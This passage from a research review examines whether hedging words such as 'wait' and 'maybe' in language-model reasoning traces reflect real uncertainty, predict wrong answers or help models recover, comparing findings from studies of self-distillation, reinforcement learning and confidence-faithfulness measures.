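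The figures for the untrained model may also contain an error. On all ten tasks, its backtracking score is exactly 0.1 below its elimination score, and its score for appeals to what is generally likely is exactly 0.2 below. Separate counts of different behaviours would be unlikely to differ by the same amount on every task. The comparison with correctness-only RL doesn't depend on these figures.

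Salimi and colleagues acknowledge as a further limitation that language models judged both the rewards and the results. They used different models for the two jobs, but both could be biased toward the same style of writing.

### Learning from a teacher that has seen the solution

Self-distillation can instead reduce hedging. One copy of a model, the student, tries to solve a problem. A second copy, the teacher, has the solution in its prompt and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the student's response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher has the solution, it probably gives words like "maybe" a lower probability, so the student learns to write them less often, even though it won't have the solution when people use it.

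Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes a model's writing. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 hard maths problems with different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column divides their counts by response length.

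| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Hedges | Hedges per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Seeing the full solution cut the number of hedges by 95%. Much of that drop comes from shorter responses, but the rate per token also fell by two-thirds, so the hedging is not a fixed habit. In the second row, seeing a solution without its trace raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but hardly changed the rate of hedging, which complicates the idea that hedging tracks uncertainty about the answer. Having reasoning to follow seems to reduce hedging much more than knowing the answer does.

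Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view. The first set lowered its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while the second cut it to 20.2%. But responses in the second set were also much shorter, at about 2,000 tokens against 12,000, so the larger drop may come from the model learning to skip steps as well as learning not to hedge.

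Training the student on its own attempts gave a similar result. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while correctness-only RL raised it slightly. In one published example, the task is to count the ways to fill a grid with digits so that the rows and columns reach given totals. The self-distilled model overlooked one of the constraints and answered 1,000. The model trained with correctness-only RL applied that constraint, checked its work several times and gave the right answer, 45.

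The harm depends on how varied the problems are. With 128 training problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised the training score and made responses up to eight times shorter, but accuracy on unfamiliar competition problems fell. Earlier work found that the method improved accuracy in chemistry, where the training and test questions share the same six main types. Expressing doubt probably matters less when a model is applying a procedure it has practised than when it has to find a new approach.

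### Does removing the hedges cause the damage?

To test this, Kim and colleagues changed the correctness-only RL algorithm to penalise the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell, but less than under self-distillation. They describe this as causal evidence that suppressing expressions of uncertainty contributes to the decline.

The experiment shows that penalising these words during training is harmful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing expressions of doubt. The responses also became shorter, and words such as "check" and "actually" can introduce a useful calculation. Penalising equally common neutral words would have been a helpful control.

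In a companion paper, Kim and colleagues ran a more direct experiment. They took wrong solutions by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off partway through, and added a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer, more than when the model continued without the sentence. Expressing doubt can evidently prompt a correction, but the test included only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the same sentence would turn a right solution into a wrong one.

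Results from suppressing such words while a model answers, without retraining it, suggest the opposite. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making "wait", "maybe" and similar words less likely saved about 1,000 tokens per response and hardly changed accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also found that blocking such words shortened responses and kept performance acceptable.

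These findings are compatible with the training experiments. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already solves 92% of MATH500, so it has little need to reconsider its answers on that test. A model blocked from using a few words can also express doubt in other words, whereas training may stop it from reconsidering at all.

Self-distillation doesn't always shorten traces, either. In the baseline version in *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026), responses grew longer during training, and average accuracy fell in only one of three Qwen3 models. The researchers then also trained the student to attend to the same parts of the problem and its own working as the teacher did, which shortened the traces and raised accuracy 4 to 8 points above the original model's in all three. Shorter traces are therefore not necessarily worse, which fits the earlier finding that RLCM improved calibration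 while hedging fell.

### How training data makes a model commit early

A model can also lose alternatives because its training examples contain no reasons for choosing one approach over another. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, where "coverage" instead means the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct. Training often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers coverage, because the attempts become too similar.

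They built a puzzle from equations such as m = n + 12, which form two chains that start from the same variable. The model has to find the value at the end of one chain. If it works forwards, it must choose a chain in the first step, and the training solutions always started on the right one with no explanation of the choice.

As two small models were trained on these solutions, their success on the first attempt rose steadily, while their success over many attempts rose and then fell. They came to assign very high probability to the first variable they wrote, whether or not it belonged to the right chain. Reordering the equations could change which chain they chose, so they had apparently learned to rely on irrelevant cues.

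The decline disappeared when the solutions worked backwards from the target, which leaves no choice to make. It also disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues kept the forward order but added a sentence explaining the choice. With that sentence, the smaller model solved 93% of puzzles on the first attempt and nearly all within 32 attempts. The decline therefore came from the missing explanation. Correctness-only RL on the forward solutions produced the same decline.

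The first token of a reasoning trace has a similar effect. DeepSeek's distilled models were trained on both direct solutions and solutions with many second thoughts, and a trace that opens with "Okay" tends to be of the second kind. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one of these models began with "First" and answered 116. When the researchers made it begin with "Okay", it wrote a much longer trace, checked the sum in two ways and gave the right answer, 146.

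But the same opening can lead to a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Greece, a smaller model answered Athens when its response started with "The". When it started with "Okay", the model wrote several paragraphs of "I'm not sure" and "Wait" before answering Thessaloniki. Since the question was the same both times, the difference in hedging came from the first word, not from the question's difficulty.

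Varying the first token can bring back some of the lost variety. Nguyen and colleagues sampled it from the eight most likely candidates and found more correct answers over many attempts than with ordinary sampling. Late in training, more random sampling worked almost as well. For one model, the chance of success within eight attempts was 73% with varied first tokens and 72% with more random sampling.

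### Which training choices widened the traces?

RL that rewards only correctness has no consistent effect on hedging. In the self-distillation study, it made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hedge slightly more. Qwen3-8B hedged much more with thinking mode off, but less with it on. Kim and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had been hedging more than necessary in thinking mode.

| Training choice | Effect on hedges or alternatives | Effect on accuracy |
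|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL on abductive problems | Little change in hedges, slightly fewer alternatives | Higher |
| The same, with rewards for coverage and direction | More of both per trace | Higher still |
| Correctness-only RL on maths | More or fewer hedges, depending on the model | Stable or higher |
| Self-distillation from full solutions, on varied maths | Far fewer hedges | Lower |
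| Fine-tuning on solutions with unexplained choices | Less variety between attempts | Higher on one attempt, lower over many |
| Fine-tuning on two kinds of solution to each problem | Variety between attempts mostly preserved | Stable |

For the last row, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on an equal mix of written solutions and computer programs. The models kept most of the variety when every problem came with both kinds, but not when half of the problems came with one kind and the rest with the other, because the models then learned to commit to one format for each problem.

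The rows are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared separate attempts, so a model could score well on their measure even if each of its traces considered only one approach. Salimi and colleagues counted explanations within a trace, and Kim and colleagues counted expressions of doubt, which may not introduce an alternative.

Even the two studies that counted hedges in the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reported very different levels before training. Salimi and colleagues' judge counted 0.87 uncertainty markers per trace, while Kim and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.4, counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per maths response. Longer responses probably explain part of the gap, since Kim and colleagues allowed up to 20,480 tokens in training and Salimi and colleagues only 2,048. The tasks, judges and definitions also differed, so Salimi and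 colleagues' rise of half a marker can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' fall of twelve expressions.

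## Does hedging in a trace predict a wrong answer?

Hedging usually predicts a wrong answer when researchers compare traces from different questions. Traces that lead to wrong answers tend to contain more hedging, and traces with no hedges mostly lead to right answers. Much of this link probably comes from difficulty, because hard questions produce both more hedging and more mistakes. The link is weaker and less consistent across several attempts at the same question.

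### Comparing doubts with checks

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, score a trace by comparing how often the model hedges with how often it checks its work. The idea is that "maybe it's 12" is less worrying if the model then recalculates. Because models express doubt in different words, the method builds separate word lists for each model:

1. Four language models each list 50 words that people use when they are uncertain and 50 that they use when testing an answer. Each model does this five times. The researchers keep words that appear in at least three of the five lists from at least three of the models, then select the ten most typical words of each kind, such as "possibly" and "maybe" for hedging and "check" and "verifying" for checking.
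2. For each model they want to score, they collect phrases of one to three words that appear in at least 9 of 90 sample traces. An embedding model, which represents meanings as lists of numbers, compares each phrase with the two sets of typical words. Phrases clearly closer to one set join that list, and the rest drop out.

The hedge-to-verify ratio is then

hedges / (checks + 1).

Suppose a trace reads "Maybe the train arrives at six. It probably stops for ten minutes. Let me check the timetable." It contains two hedges and one check, so the ratio is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. Without the last sentence, the ratio would be 2 / (0 + 1) = 2, which indicates more unresolved doubt. Writing "let me check" lowers the ratio even if the model then checks nothing.

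"Check" is also one of the nine words that Kim and colleagues use as signs of doubt, so "Let me check" raises their doubt count but lowers Pandey and colleagues' ratio.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Their full score, SELFDOUBT, combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence, after putting both on the same scale. The table compares it with other methods, including semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. The last column leaves out traces with no hedges.

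| Method | Traces per question | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, traces with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 1 | 0.790 | 0.757 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 | 0.715 |
| Ratio alone | 1 | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Stated confidence alone | 1 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 | 0.725 |

The ratio separates right from wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy, with a tenth of the compute. SELFDOUBT does better than both, but its lead over trace length combined with stated confidence was not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't include a plain count of hedges, so it is unclear how much the checking words contribute.

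Much of the ratio's predictive power comes from whether the trace contains any hedge. About a quarter of the traces had none, and 96.1% of those ended in a correct answer. The overall accuracy implies that about 75% of the rest did too. Among traces with at least one hedge, the ratio alone predicted correctness less well than semantic entropy or stated confidence.

Pandey and colleagues also estimate that traces without hedges are 99.4% accurate, after correcting for faulty answer keys and ambiguous questions. But they reviewed only the 54 answers marked wrong, so the correction could only raise the figure. Some of the 1,330 answers marked right may have been wrong.

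The share of traces without hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's provider supplies only a summary of the trace, which may leave hedges out. Gemini's traces are also summaries, but only 7 of 775 had no hedges, and 4 of those 7 ended in correct answers.

### Which behaviours go with correct answers?

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compares nine behaviours, including hedging, in reasoning models and ordinary ones. The researchers collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about images. GPT-4o judged whether each trace showed each behaviour.

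Their measure, behavioral lift, is the accuracy of traces with a behaviour minus the accuracy of traces without it:

Lift = Pr(correct | behaviour present) − Pr(correct | behaviour absent).

On text questions, traces that expressed uncertainty were correct 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for traces that did not. This difference in accuracy, or lift, is −13.9 percentage points. The table shows the lift for six behaviours on all text questions and how often each behaviour appeared on MATH500, one of the three text sets.

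| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 |
| Noting the limits of the information | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 |
| Using the right facts or methods | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 |

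The first three behaviours are much more common in reasoning models but have little or no positive association with correct answers, while the behaviours with the highest lift are about equally common in both kinds of model. Nyandwi and colleagues call this pattern the amplification–lift gap. Longer traces explain only part of the difference in hedging, since a difference remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length.

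Hedging can appear without reinforcement learning. Of two versions of OLMo-3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, the one trained to reason expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of traces and the ordinary one in 1.0%.

The very high lift for well-matched confidence is less convincing because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it labelled the traces. It may have been less likely to apply this label when the model's answer was wrong. By the study's definition, a model that expresses uncertainty when its reasoning is weak has well-matched confidence, even if its answer is wrong. Yet 30.8% of the wrong text traces expressed uncertainty, and only 0.6% of them received this label. The label therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the answer was correct.

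Nyandwi and colleagues respond that the label was also rare on lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. The same judge decided which answers were lucky guesses, so this offers only limited reassurance. The result for expressing uncertainty is more reliable, since a judge can recognise "I'm not sure" without knowing the answer.

### Hedges in short explanations

Words of doubt were also associated with errors in a study of classroom teaching. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in maths lessons and briefly explain each label. The labels included restating a student's words and asking a student to justify an answer.

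The researchers compared 30,300 of these labels with labels from trained maths educators. Tentative words, such as "might" and "could", were more common in explanations of wrong labels. So were self-reflective words, such as "think" and "realize". Words like "because" were more common in explanations of correct labels, at 0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12 for wrong labels. At that rate, most short explanations contain none of these words.

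A classifier given only the words of an explanation predicted whether the label was correct with 81.1% accuracy. It could use any word. For instance, "verbatim" was evidence that a label for restating was correct. The 81.1% therefore doesn't measure how well hedges alone predict errors.

Some of the tentative words don't express the model's own doubt. In one of the study's examples, Gemini mislabels a remark and explains that the teacher is clarifying "the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". Ahtisham and colleagues read this "might" as a sign of uncertainty, but it is part of the idea the teacher is discussing.

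These explanations are also not reasoning traces, because the models wrote them to justify their labels. They are closer to the final answers that Sadi and colleagues studied, in which hedges were only a weak sign of error.

### Several attempts at the same question

All of these comparisons mix easy and hard questions, which can create a link between hedging and errors even if hedging does no harm. Here are invented results for 100 attempts at an easy problem and 100 at a hard one:

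| Problem | Attempts with hedges | Correct | Attempts without hedges | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Hard | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 78 (78%) |

Hedging has an overall lift of −28 points only because most of it occurs on the hard problem. It makes no difference to accuracy on the easy problem, and on the hard one, attempts with hedges are correct more often than those without.

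Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH500 problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B, then compared traces of the same problem that did and did not express uncertainty. In the thinking version, traces that expressed uncertainty were about as accurate as those that didn't (+0.6 points, 95% confidence interval −2.1 to +3.4). In the ordinary version, they were 9.4 points less accurate.

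For this reasoning model, then, doubt seems to be more informative about the problem than about whether a particular attempt will succeed. But the test recorded only whether a trace expressed uncertainty, so a trace with one "maybe" counted the same as one with fifty.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) measured hedge density and found a different result. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, wrong attempts had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than correct ones, after adjusting for the puzzle, the model and the trace length. On a second set of tasks, the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment accounts for each puzzle's average difficulty, but a puzzle that is unusually hard for one model could still produce both more hedges and more errors.

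Comparing traces for the same question doesn't show what causes what, either. A model may hedge because it has already made a mistake, and the hedge may then help it recover. The two effects could cancel out, leaving no overall link between hedging and accuracy.

### Can expressing doubt help a model recover?

Kim and colleagues argue in their paper on information allocation that hedging in a trace can predict a wrong answer. They divide reasoning into carrying out the steps of a solution and expressing uncertainty about whether the solution is going well. A model that only carries out steps can correct itself when an error is obvious, such as a negative length. But a solution can also go wrong while every step still looks plausible, which they call silent divergence. Something other than a visible error must then prompt the model to recheck its work.

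In their account, writing "wait, is that correct?" provides one. A model chooses each new token based on the text so far, so putting a doubt into words makes it available to the later reasoning. (The model's internal activations also carry information forward, so doubt that it never writes down could still have an effect.)

They support this with a proof. It measures uncertainty about the answer as entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. The proof assumes that every expression of doubt lowers the entropy by at least δ while it is above some threshold, and that no other step raises it. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, the average number of steps needed to reach the threshold is at most

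H₀ / (ρδ),

where H₀ is the starting entropy. With H₀ = 3 bits, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that is 600 steps. (The published bound subtracts the threshold from H₀, which makes it slightly too small, because the last step can take the entropy below the threshold.)

The proof assumes that expressing doubt is informative, so it can't be evidence for that claim. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer, and its entropy would then be low too.

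The experiments are more informative. When Kim and colleagues added a sentence of doubt to failed solutions, even "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right" helped, though it contains no instruction to check anything. When 90% of the solution was already written, the models almost never recovered without such a sentence, and adding one helped the most. A neutral sentence of similar length would have been a useful control, since any interruption might help.

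They also fine-tuned models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, which the models wrote after being told not to express doubt. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 50% to 30% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 80% to 43.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first drop is six problems. The original 32-billion-parameter model scored from 50% to 80% depending on how its answers were sampled, and the comparison uses the highest figure.

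Most doubts that models express without a visible error are false alarms. In a sample of 320 responses from four reasoning models, GPT-5 judged that the models were on a wrong path at 24.4% of the points where they expressed such doubts. The share ranged from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To know whether doubt is informative, we would also need to know how often the models were on a wrong path when they expressed no doubt. Doubt would be a useful warning if that rate were 5%, but uninformative if it were 25%.

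False alarms can still be worthwhile if checking takes few tokens and errors would otherwise go unnoticed. A model that rechecks three correct steps for every wrong one uses extra tokens, but it may avoid a wrong answer.

### Why the results can coexist

A hedge can both indicate that a problem is hard and help the model solve it. Kim and colleagues found more words of doubt on harder maths problems and in smaller models, where errors are also more common. This fits the negative lift across questions and doesn't conflict with the finding that a sentence of doubt can turn a failed solution into a correct one.

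The benefit of hedging seems to depend on what the model does next. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) divided 500 traces from five open models into types of activity, such as analysing the problem, exploring ideas and monitoring progress. Moves from exploring to monitoring, or from exploring back to analysis, were among the strongest predictors of a correct answer. Nyandwi and colleagues likewise found that when a trace contained a reasoning failure, final-answer accuracy was 39 points higher if the model corrected an earlier step.

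Prompting a model to express more doubt can lower its accuracy. Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step, which raised the share of MATH500 traces with expressed uncertainty from 55.0% to 97.6%. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on a second set of maths questions. A different prompt, which told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, raised accuracy to 90.6% and 62.0%. Both prompts changed several behaviours at once, so the effect may not come from the hedges alone. But constant doubt doesn't indicate which step to recheck, whereas the added sentences in Kim and colleagues' experiment always followed at least part of a failed solution.

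Other hedges may be little more than habit. Scalena and colleagues looked at the first three words of each sentence and found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after the model settled on its answer. A hedge is also less informative in a model that hedges in almost every trace. In Pandey and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 4B hedged in 96% of its traces and gpt-oss-120b in 74%, so the presence of a hedge in a Qwen3 4B trace is very weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

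## Do the hedges match the model's internal confidence?

Hedges in reasoning traces match internal confidence only loosely. Fine-tuning on another model's traces can make a model sound far less certain while estimates of its internal confidence hardly change. But those estimates disagree with one another, so part of the mismatch may come from how researchers measure confidence.

### Scoring how certain each step sounds

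Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, split a trace into steps at its blank lines and give each step two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, D, is how certain the step sounds to a reader. Internal confidence, C, is an estimate of how certain the model is. The step's faithfulness is

1 − |D − C|,

and the score for the whole trace is the average over its steps. Here is an invented trace about a train:

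| Step | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The train leaves at three and takes two hours." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "Wait, maybe that's the winter timetable." | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| "So it arrives at five." | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The trace scores 0.77. The middle step lowers the score because it is worded doubtfully while the model's internal confidence is high. Confident wording with low internal confidence would lower it just as much.

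A trace can score well under this formula if its tone is at about the right level, even if that tone never changes. If all three steps had a decisiveness of 0.75, the trace would score 0.87, though a reader could no longer tell which step was in doubt. Similarly, a model that always states the same confidence can have a perfect ECE.

Gani and colleagues partly correct for this when they score a whole dataset. They sort the traces by internal confidence, divide them into groups of equal size, and weight each group by the range of confidence it covers. This prevents a model from scoring well only because most of its traces have similar confidence. But a model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.9 could still score about 0.925 if its decisiveness were always 0.75.

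Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores decisiveness, using a prompt with rated examples. "The answer is 100" is rated 1, and a sentence saying that someone was "probably born in Épinal" is rated 0.689. Gemini's scores correlated at 0.88 with human ratings of short hedged answers and at 0.63 with ratings of longer texts.

Neither check used reasoning traces, which contain many questions such as "What is the next term?" The only example in the prompt that consists entirely of questions is rated 0.011. A judge that follows this example could mistake a question that merely introduces a calculation for extreme doubt.

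### Three estimates of internal confidence

Gani and colleagues estimate internal confidence in three ways:

- **Token probabilities.** A method called DeepConf takes the five most likely next tokens at each position and averages their negative log probabilities. The average is high when one token dominates, because the other four then have tiny probabilities. The researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1. If the top token has a probability of 99% and the other four share the rest equally, the score is 0.60. If all five have 20%, it is 0.20.
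- **Hidden states.** Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) also starts from token probabilities, but it uses the model's hidden states to pick out tokens that relate closely to the previous step. It then adds 40% of the current step's value to 60% of the running value. If three steps have values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, their scores are 0.90, 0.74 and 0.80, so a brief doubt looks smaller than it was.
- **Resampling.** The researchers keep the question and all the steps before a given one, and have the model continue from there ten times. A small judge model checks each continuation against the original step. If eight are consistent with it, the confidence is 0.8. Because this is expensive, they test at most 20 steps per trace.

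Starting from the same prefix solves a problem with ordinary resampling, where two complete traces for the same question may take different routes and have no matching steps to compare.

### Results for seven models

The study covers seven open models and five datasets: competition maths (AIME), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and stories that require several steps of inference (MuSR). The full results cover two of the models, QwQ-32B and R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces. Without special prompts, their faithfulness scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.65 to 0.79. These scores are less impressive given that a model can score well without varying its tone.

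The smaller model's tone gave little indication of how often it was right. It answered 76.2% of LegalBench questions correctly but only 6.3% of HLE questions, yet its average decisiveness was 0.67 on LegalBench and 0.68 on HLE. Its internal confidence was also similar on both, whether measured by token probabilities or hidden states. Its tone therefore reflected its internal confidence fairly well on HLE, but that confidence was far too high.

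More often than not, the models sounded less certain than they were. Internal confidence exceeded decisiveness in 65% of examples when the researchers measured it from hidden states, and in 54% when they used token probabilities. When they used resampling, confidence exceeded decisiveness about as often as it fell short. These shares depend on how the researchers scaled the scores. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 when calculating token-based confidence would raise every value below the cap, so more traces would seem to hedge too much.

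### Learning to sound doubtful

Gani and colleagues tested what reasoning training changes by comparing two ordinary models with versions of them that other researchers had fine-tuned on maths and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. The last column uses hidden-state confidence.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | Confidence, hidden states | Confidence, token probabilities | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
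| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 |

On SuperGPQA, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell by 0.375, while its hidden-state confidence stayed near 0.92. Its token-based confidence fell by 0.087, so a little of the new doubt may reflect lower internal confidence. Llama's tone also became much more doubtful on SuperGPQA, but both estimates of its confidence rose.

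This is good evidence that a model can pick up a hesitant style without becoming less confident. But the twins learned by imitating R1's traces and did not go through reinforcement learning. An RL-trained model's hedges could match its confidence better or worse than theirs do.

The size of the drop is uncertain. The twins' traces were about 8 to 11 times as long as the ordinary models' answers, and included exploration and self-questioning that a finished solution leaves out. If Gemini scored the self-questioning as doubt, its scores exaggerated the change in tone.

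Token probabilities also measure certainty about the next word, which can differ from certainty about the answer. After "Wait,", a model may assign a very high probability to "maybe". The step would then have high measured confidence and a doubtful tone, even if the model was uncertain about the answer.

### Distillation and prompting

Imitating R1 doesn't always make a model less faithful. Gani and colleagues compared R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on R1's traces, with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base. When they measured confidence from token probabilities, Qwen3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.546 on HLE and 0.586 on LegalBench, because it hedged a lot while its confidence was very high. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0.785 and 0.793. It sounded more certain than Qwen3-8B, and its token-based confidence was lower. The effect of imitation seems to depend on how the model wrote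 before, since the ordinary models in the comparison of twins had hedged much less than Qwen3-8B.

The full R1 sounded less certain than this smaller model and had lower token-based confidence, although it answered more questions correctly. Their faithfulness scores on SuperGPQA were nearly the same, at 0.769 for R1 and 0.766 for the smaller model. Models with similar scores can therefore express doubt differently. Many studies of hedging use small models distilled from R1, so their results may not apply to R1 itself.

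Prompting did not help. One prompt told the models to express confidence "based solely on your OWN perception", and another also gave them 17 phrases with probabilities, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). In earlier work, such prompts had made ordinary models more faithful, but here the average change was close to zero. In the RLCR experiments, asking a model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty also did little to improve its calibration.

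The prompts sometimes improved the answers. With the list of phrases, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 62.8% to 77.2%, but its faithfulness hardly changed.

### When the estimates disagree

The main reservation about these results is that "internal confidence" may not be a single quantity, since the same hedges seem to match it fairly well or hardly at all depending on how it is estimated. For whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.631 with confidence estimated from token probabilities but only 0.104 with confidence estimated by resampling. For individual steps, the correlations were 0.445 for token probabilities, 0.210 for hidden states and 0.163 for resampling.

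In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier legal decision. Its trace included the hedge "the absence of prior case details makes it speculative", and its average decisiveness was 0.565. The model's internal confidence was 0.676 when estimated from token probabilities, 0.726 from hidden states and 0.880 from resampling. The trace's faithfulness was 0.870 using token probabilities and 0.615 using resampling.

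Resampling measures whether the model would write a similar step again. If all ten continuations raise the same doubt, the estimated confidence is 1, and an accurate expression of that doubt counts as unfaithful. Token probabilities could have the opposite bias. If hesitant passages can continue in many ways, their token-based confidence will be low, so it would correlate with tone whether or not the model doubts its answer.

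Readers can be right to doubt an answer because of its hedges even when those hedges are unfaithful. In one MuSR story, a camera lens is kept in a safe, and the question is where a character would look for it. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B wrongly chose the storage area. Its trace had a decisiveness of only 0.427, but resampling gave a confidence of 0.927, so the hedges counted as mostly unfaithful.

### Following uncertainty through a trace

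Token-level uncertainty does carry information about the answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured how uncertainty changed over the course of a trace in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used three measures:

- the entropy of the next-token probabilities
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when p is one half
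- a measure based on how sensitive that probability is to small changes in the model's weights

The researchers applied each measure both to the next token and to the model's eventual answer. For each of the six combinations, they recorded its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely its values followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 on school-level maths problems. It was less reliable on logic puzzles, where its AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.799.

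Traces that led to wrong answers generally had higher uncertainty, and in most cases their uncertainty fell less as the trace went on. The paper's discussion says a steeper fall indicates a wrong answer, which contradicts its abstract and most of its detailed results.

Grünefeld and colleagues did not count hedges, so their work doesn't show whether hedges follow these signals. But two of their traces show a model considering two readings of an ambiguous question. In two versions of a problem that asked how much more likely one event was than another, Qwen3-0.6B correctly calculated the probabilities as 50% and 25%. Both times, it considered the difference (25 percentage points) and the ratio (200%). It chose the difference, which was the dataset's reference answer, in one version and the ratio in the other.

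When the model settled on the ratio, its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average for the surrounding text. In the correct trace, uncertainty reached a local peak when the model settled on the difference. We would expect this if the model were unsure which reading to choose. But the researchers selected this pair of traces as an illustration, and the largest peaks were at the start of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, where the model was not choosing between readings.

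### Do hedge words have stable meanings?

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when its internal confidence was 90%, a reader could learn what the word meant for that model, even though most people use it when they are less certain. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests this weaker standard with 13 models and 11 datasets.

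The researchers sample additional responses to each question and define a sentence's confidence as the share of those responses that don't contradict it. A hedge's value is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its value is 0.75.

The hedges' values from one part of a dataset predicted confidence fairly well in another part of it, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16. Across datasets, the average errors were 0.12 to 0.29. Even the smaller errors are weak evidence that the words have distinct meanings, because different hedges had similar values. If "perhaps" and "almost certainly" both have a value of about 0.8, predicting 0.8 every time will produce small errors.

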